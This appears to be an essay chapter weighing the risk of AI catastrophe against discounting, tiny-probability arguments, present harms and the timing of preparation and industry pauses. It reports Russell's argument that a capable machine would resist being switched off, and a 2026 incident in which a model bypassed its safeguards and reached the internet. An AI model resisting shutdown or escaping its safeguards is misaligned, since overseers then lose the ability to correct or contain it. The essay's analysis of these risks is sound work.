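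A rate of 3% can have several sources, and they don't all apply to a catastrophe. The usual breakdown is

$$r = \delta + \eta g,$$

where $g$ is the growth in income per person and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. The remaining term, $\delta$, is pure time preference, which means giving a harm less weight only because it happens later. If incomes grow 2% a year and $\eta$ is 1.5, the rate is 3% with no pure time preference at all. This is a sensible way to value a dollar that goes to richer people in 2076. It is a poor way to value their deaths, and in any case a catastrophe might leave them with no extra income.

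The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who laid the foundations for this formula in 1928, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, although three years earlier he had told a Cambridge discussion club that the eventual death of the universe hardly troubled him because its present value at compound discount was almost nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against discounting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child, he wrote, the injury is no less bad because it happens a century later, just as it would be no less bad a thousand miles away. He calculated that at 5% a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

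Parfit granted that distant effects are often harder to predict, but he thought people should discount them for being unlikely, not for being late. In the formula for precautions, that means lowering $p$ or $q$ without changing $w$. Anyone who lowers $p$ because AGI seems remote, and then discounts heavily because the future is uncertain, counts the same doubt twice.

The main argument for some pure time preference is that morality would demand too much without it. A benefit of one dollar a year forever is worth about $33 now if discounted at 3%, and $1,000 at 0.1%. At 0% it is worth more than any finite sum, so if incomes didn't grow, the present generation would have to accept almost any sacrifice to secure it. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought nobody owes that much to the future, and that people may reasonably care more about themselves and those close to them. Many economists also argue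 that governments should respect the impatience people show when they save and borrow.

These are good objections to treating all generations exactly alike. But as Parfit pointed out, partiality towards people we know doesn't make it acceptable to injure strangers. Someone who builds a dangerous machine may be injuring people, not just failing to help them. Many of the people at risk are also already alive, and a child who is ten in 2026 will be 34 in 2050.

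The economist Nicholas Stern used the 0.1% figure in his 2006 review of climate change for a different reason. He thought nearly all pure time preference was wrong but wanted to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 10% in a century. Using that discount rate to decide whether extinction is worth preventing would be odd, because it would treat the danger of extinction as a reason to care less about preventing it.

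### How likely is a catastrophe?

Few forecasts put a very low probability on machines surpassing people this century, at least at intellectual work. Even Davidson, who made his estimate without considering what AI systems could do, put the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 20%. There is much less agreement about what would happen next.

Russell expects trouble because developers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and no one can write down everything people care about. A sufficiently capable machine would resist being switched off, since it couldn't achieve its objective if it were off. LeCun has said that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that it would emerge anyway as a step towards almost any goal. His argument is serious for a machine that plans far ahead to achieve a single goal, but it applies less to a system whose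 designers have trained it to accept correction. Russell himself calls the risks neither minimal nor insuperable.

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) accepts that AI poses problems nobody can yet solve, but he distinguishes these from problems we have no good reason to think we will ever solve. He thinks researchers will probably find a way to keep a superintelligence friendly. He may well be right, but such problems usually get solved because somebody works on them, so expecting success is a poor reason to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusts advanced societies' culture of safety to remove the danger. Russell makes much the same reply to him, saying that this culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong.

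Surveys of AI researchers do little to settle how large the risk is. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), AI scientists on average put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 8% and of an outcome that was good on balance at 40%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher put the probability of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. Nobody has checked probabilities of this kind against events, and knowing how to build AI may not help much in judging how societies would cope with it.

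The table combines two chances of arrival by 2100 with three views of the danger.

| Catastrophe if machines surpass people | Risk if arrival is 80% likely | Risk if arrival is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 5,000 |
| One in a million | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 5 million |

The risk differs by a factor of four between the two columns and by a factor of 50,000 between the top and bottom rows. A sceptic who wants to dismiss the risk would therefore do much better to argue about control than about dates.

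### Pascal's mugging

If a big enough loss can outweigh any improbability, people can persuade one another to do almost anything. In a thought experiment that Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minute chance of receiving it seems worth more than the wallet.

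In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that Pascal should keep his money because people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that someone who doesn't, and always takes the gamble with the best average result, will very probably end up poor and near death without gaining anything.

The opposite view, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that for any modest good that is certain and any probability above zero, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, tests this view with a choice between two charities. Giving $2,000 to one is certain to save a life by preventing malaria. The other studies how to run minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, with perhaps a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of making infinitely many blissful lives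 possible. Wilkinson's intuition is against funding the research, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism has even worse implications.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* gives an example of how this can happen. The devil offers a dying woman ten more happy years instead of one, with a 99.9% chance that he delivers and immediate death otherwise. She accepts. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous probability, then a thousand, and so on. Each trade looks good, since the prize grows tenfold and the chance hardly changes. After 50,000 trades, her chance of living is

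$$0.999^{50{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-22}.$$

To avoid this, she has to refuse a trade that looks just like those she has already accepted, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that tiny chances don't matter, because people are bad at reasoning about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when a fingerprint match had a 1 in 100 chance of being false as when it had a 1 in a million chance.

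Philosophers haven't settled the dispute. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both "timid" and "reckless" views about such gambles. Some of the principles that lead to fanaticism also contradict one another when extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a more practical reason to ignore some very low probabilities: the evidence for them can be too poor to support any figure above zero.

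When the date is unknown, Monton's rule of ignoring very small probabilities makes sense only if it is applied to the total risk. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in the next 50 years, with every day equally likely. The chance for any one day is then about 1 in 36,500. Someone who ignored every probability below 1 in 10,000 and considered each day separately would ignore the whole 50%.

That total is tiny only if $q$ is. Price says that Pascal's mugging isn't really relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far too large. This is right for a government deciding whether to take the risk seriously, but less clearly right for a donor whose $2,000 might lower the risk by one part in a trillion, because the donor's chance of making any difference is tiny even if the risk is 5%. The donor is like a voter in a large election, who will almost certainly not decide the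 result. Most people don't think voting is fanatical, but they would if the chance of deciding the result were 1 in $10^{30}$.

### Thorstad's arithmetic

Some estimates of what is at stake count everyone who might live over the next billion years. On those estimates, spending money to reduce the chance of extinction even minutely looks better than spending it on anything else. Thorstad objects that these calculations usually assume an extremely safe future. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, the average risk of extinction must be no more than about 1 in 700,000 per century. Anyone who puts this century's risk at 5% or 20% has to explain why it will fall so far.

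In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he uses a simple model to show how much this matters. Let every century that humanity survives be worth $v$, and let the risk of extinction be $r$ in each century (here $r$ is a risk, not a discount rate). The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \cdots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

Removing all the risk from this century, and none from later ones, raises this to $v/r$. The gain is

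$$\frac{v}{r} - \frac{v(1-r)}{r} = v.$$

Removing the risk for a century is worth exactly one century, however high the risk is, because when the risk is higher there is more of it to remove but a shorter future to save.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century gives humanity an expected future worth $1{,}000v$, so removing the 20% is worth $200v$. Some people think that a friendly superintelligence would make the world this safe by preventing other disasters. That is possible, but Thorstad can reasonably ask for an argument, since most people who worry about AI also expect technology to keep producing new dangers.

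His criticism is a good reason to distrust figures with dozens of zeros, but it does little to justify ignoring AI, because the case for concern doesn't depend on the distant future. A 1% chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive now means an expected loss of 80 million lives. Discounting at 3% a year gives the distant future almost no weight, but it removes only part of that loss.

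### Does concern about the future crowd out present harms?

Ng also complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". By 2017, he was saying that the hype whitewashed the much more serious problem of job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). *Nature* urged people in a June 2023 editorial to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also warned against distraction, though it didn't rule out catastrophe. The paper adds a complaint from poorer countries that wealthy people's fears about the future attract investment while people elsewhere are already suffering.

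The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited between February and June 2024. All were American except for 1,500 Britons, and each sample was balanced for gender and political ideology. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI threatening humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ only in content.

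Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were, and how much they would matter. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first study, it raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Every group in the third study rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

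One result pointed towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. In the third study, the rating was 0.11 points higher instead. The figures imply a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher, which is good evidence against an effect as large as the second study's, but not against a small one.

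These experiments measured what individuals thought after reading five short items. Participants could rate every harm as serious, but a ministry that pays ten people to study superintelligence can't spend the same money on investigating biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

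Price replied to *Nature* that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that decisions about today's systems may limit what is possible later. That reply is enough when one measure addresses both risks. For example, a rule requiring companies to report serious failures would help someone refused a loan by a faulty program as well as someone worried about losing control of a stronger one. When no single measure addresses both, officials have to choose. They would need to compare what an extra dollar achieves in each area, because neither proof that a present harm is real nor the size of a possible catastrophe is enough to decide where that dollar should go.

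## Should preparation start now or wait for clearer signs?

A risk can be worth taking seriously and still be better dealt with later. People who wait ten years to prepare will know more about the machines, but they may not have enough time left.

### What improves with waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord weighed these two effects against each other. His case for waiting is that people foresee the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may find that developers have built another kind, or that companies would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

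Other kinds of work lose value with delay. Correcting a field's direction helps more the earlier it happens. Skills and political influence last, so acquiring them early is more useful. Recruitment compounds, and Ord guessed that one hour of it could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, with each step finished before the next can start. Ord was least sure how much this last point mattered, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

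Ord therefore advised spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and recruitment, and leaving most research on specific dangers until later. He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. That decade ended in 2024, and by March 2026 his own median for transformative AI was 2038. Researchers can now also experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. These changes make his reasons for postponing specific research much weaker.

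David Collingridge had described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to reverse. For example, a legislature can repeal a rule requiring companies to report accidents, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

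### What starting now buys

Suppose that a precaution takes $L$ years to prepare, and that the alternative to starting now is to start in $d$ years. (In the earlier formula for precautions, $L$ was the size of the loss.) If AGI arrives within $L$ years, the precaution isn't ready either way. If AGI arrives after $L + d$ years, it is ready either way. The head start matters only if AGI arrives in between, so its value is

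$$[F(L+d) - F(L)] \times R \times H - C.$$

Here $F(t)$ is the chance that AGI arrives within $t$ years, $R$ is how much the finished precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe, $H$ is the harm a catastrophe would do, and $C$ is the extra cost of starting early.

The mixture of four views in the section on combining estimates gives a 51.3% chance of AGI within 15 years and a 60.2% chance within 25. If preparation takes 15 years, starting in 2027 instead of 2037 helps only if AGI arrives between 15 and 25 years from now, which has about a 9% chance. The same mixture gives a 90% chance that AGI arrives eventually, but using that figure to argue for the earlier start would exaggerate the benefit tenfold.

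A precaution that takes less time to prepare gains much more from a prompt start:

| Preparation takes | AGI arrives before it is ready, even starting now | Head start matters, compared with waiting 1 year | Head start matters, compared with waiting 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | 7% | 37% |
| 5 years | 31% | 3% | 21% |
| 10 years | 44% | 2% | 12% |
| 15 years | 51% | 1% | 9% |

People who expect AGI soonest therefore have the least reason to begin a 15-year programme. If the median wait for AGI is 3 years, starting the programme now instead of in ten years has a 3% chance of making a difference, compared with 17% if the median wait is 20 years. For a precaution that takes one year, the chances are 71% with the 3-year median and 28% with the 20-year median.

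The formula assigns no value to a half-finished precaution, which often understates its value. If each year of a 15-year programme removed an equal share of the risk that the full programme would remove, the head start would be worth the same as a 19% chance of the whole benefit, about twice the original figure.

Suppose that AGI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and that the finished programme would remove a tenth of that danger. With eight billion people alive, a 9% chance of mattering is worth about 3.6 million lives on average, before subtracting the cost. Discounting at 3% a year would reduce that by between a third and a half. But the tenth is invented, and if the programme removed only a thousandth of the danger, the benefit would be a hundred times smaller.

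The calculation can also include Ord's point about better information. Suppose people can run only one 15-year programme, and it would work better if it began in ten years. A programme begun now would finish before any arrival more than 15 years away, which has a 39% chance in the mixture. If they wait, it would finish in time only for arrivals more than 25 years away, which have a 30% chance. Ignoring costs, beginning now is better if the early programme would be at least 77% as effective as the later one. Someone certain of the 3-year view should begin now even if the early programme would be only 10% as effective, which is roughly the penalty Ord suggested.

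According to the table, delaying a 15-year programme by one year does very little harm. That is a fair argument for gathering another year's evidence, as long as people don't repeat it every year.

### Will anyone recognise the signs?

Waiting for clearer signs works only if the signs come in time and people act on them. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no sign short of a working AGI will persuade everyone that AGI is near. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. When the groups consisted of three real students, no one reacted in five of the eight groups.

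Yudkowsky thinks the students were less worried about wasting effort than about looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He thinks evidence about AGI will always be like the smoke, so people who act on it will risk looking foolish.

Yudkowsky's historical examples show that even insiders can miss what is coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he produced one three years later. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. The second case also shows that some insiders do see what is coming. Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard saw the same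 evidence in 1939 and began pressing for secrecy and government action without waiting for Fermi to agree.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that experts will keep disagreeing. METR's November report on Anthropic persuaded Lifland and colleagues to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but it left Davidson unsure about an intelligence explosion. Naam saw much slower progress at other companies.

Yudkowsky's predictions about how people would behave have held up less well. He predicted that the heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles about how foolish it was to worry when AGI was almost here. But in September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for a slower pace of development. People in the field no longer look foolish for saying that AGI may be near. He allowed that the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end, so nobody can judge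 his prediction until AGI arrives or fails to arrive.

People also acted that year without agreeing about AGI. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of most of its capable models in September after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. A company can recognize that as a problem without knowing when AGI will arrive. Universal agreement is too much to wait for, and a particular measure requires only evidence relevant to it.

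A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay noted that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments could likewise decide in advance what to do if a given sign appeared. Sarma and colleagues suggest dropping plans that assume AGI is far off if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

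Both triggers could be close, and neither is easy to check. In March 2026, METR gave 16 hours as a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, from there would take 2.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that would happen around the end of 2026, but METR's tasks can't measure anything that long. Anthropic's 26% figure is for research that Claude leads, which may not be what Sarma and colleagues mean by automation.

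They also warn against tying fixed responses to such indicators. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and crossed other remarkable thresholds, but no single one changed policy dramatically. An indicator can also stop being useful quickly. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was still well below experts, but by September GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the test's hardest tier. They are right that annual reviews would be too slow if AGI arrives in the late 2020s.

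An official who rejects automatic triggers can still commit to holding a review when a trigger's conditions are met. Without some such commitment, people who postpone action tend to keep postponing it. Yudkowsky recalls that people who planned to donate to his research institute "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" when that year ended.

### What can wait

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on the date, and match each policy to the evidence that should trigger it. The table is based on their reasoning.

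| Measure | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government expertise, independent testing, safety research | Now | Useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050 |
| Safeguards against a dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens | When tests show the ability, before release | The danger begins when the model exists |
| Retraining and extra unemployment pay | Build the systems now, expand them when jobs disappear | New laws and offices take years to set up |
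| Strict rules that make sense only if AGI is near | While the evidence favours early dates, with regular reviews | Expensive if AGI is decades away |

The second row depends on the first, because officials can't respond to a dangerous ability before release unless they already have people who can test for it and companies willing to give them access. Waiting can fail even when a problem is visible as it arrives, as in the third row. A government can track rising unemployment each month, but it needs longer than that to create a retraining system.

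Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the measures in the first row won't be ready in time if AGI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders expect. They recommend starting immediately on those that can be finished quickly, as the formula also implies.

### The costs of being early

The usual argument for preparing early is that starting too late could be much worse than starting too soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be enormous. If it arrives in 2050, a country that began preparing in the 2020s will only have hired experts and built testing laboratories earlier than necessary.

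Sarma and colleagues present this argument and then the case against relying on it too heavily. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to a present one. If rules are written too soon, large companies may be able to afford to comply when smaller rivals can't, and the rules may hinder people who use AI for defence. They may also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. An appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any extra spending if nobody asks what the spending achieves. In the formula, these are reasons to raise $C$ and to doubt a large $R$.

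Acting early also has risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways that a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If companies ignore a warning and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave it lose credibility and influence. A pause could also move work to less careful countries or to the military, or let chips and algorithms improve in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

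Bostrom's larger concern is the benefit people lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that a superintelligence on humanity's side could prevent most of those deaths. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and that success would cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises average life expectancy whenever

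$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below 97%. This startling figure depends on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

Launching now or never is not the only choice, because safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. Let the risk start at $p_0$ and fall at a continuous rate $r$, and let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the yearly death rates before and after success, here 1/40 and 1/1400. In Bostrom's model, the delay that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is

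$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1},$$

or no delay at all if this is negative. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 5% justifies no delay, 20% justifies about eight months and 50% about nine years. Discounting at 3% a year lengthens the delay for a starting risk of 20% to about two and a half years, because the extra centuries of life then count for less.

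Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This requires someone to recognise AGI when it arrives and to be able to pause then. He acknowledges that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so one that paused alone would soon lose its lead. If AI systems were doing the research by then, the most dangerous improvements might come within those months.

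The model also counts only people who are alive now. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that anyone seeking the best date overall must consider other factors, including how to minimise existential risk. Someone who cares about future generations would usually accept a longer delay, since extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing. Not all living people accept his conclusion either. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he is 65.

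### Slowing down instead

A slowdown gives every preparation more time. If AGI arrived two years later than it otherwise would, the mixture implies that a five-year programme begun now would be 9 percentage points more likely to be ready in time, and a 15-year programme about 2.5 points more likely. Slowing down therefore helps most when people use the time for work they can finish quickly.

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They don't think companies are on course to make a superhuman AI researcher that reliably does what people intend, and they think China could probably steal the method for training it. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as they expect, almost nothing that takes five years to prepare will be ready.

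Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, able to cope with whatever AI does. They favour stronger defences, more expertise in government and better reporting of accidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, partly because everyone would depend on those few not failing. Their approach suits a world in which AI spreads gradually and people can learn from small accidents. But much of it takes years, so it offers little protection if AI takes over AI research in 2027. The two camps agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since better testing and security help on either forecast. They disagree mainly about a pause, whose value depends heavily on the date.

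Dario Amodei took a position between them on 12 September. ETV Bharat quotes his appeal to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

The next steps were mostly about supervision. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*. On 3 December they agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These preparations have a very short lead time, but they don't slow anything down.

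Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was putting off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security work, and that more than a hundred other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

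Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. If it trained such a model every four months, the wait would take up less than an eighth of each cycle, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. According to the longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for much stronger models. That would take up half to three-quarters of the same cycle and might noticeably slow the feedback.

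OpenAI proposed a different limit the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want to cap how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the cap only as safeguards improve. Enforcing the cap requires measuring intelligence, and they suggest using how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate this differently, which makes their models hard to compare.

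None of these steps is a joint slowdown, which might break competition law if rivals agreed to it among themselves. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether companies may make such an agreement. A law would remove that problem. Amodei says it should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where the frontier begins.
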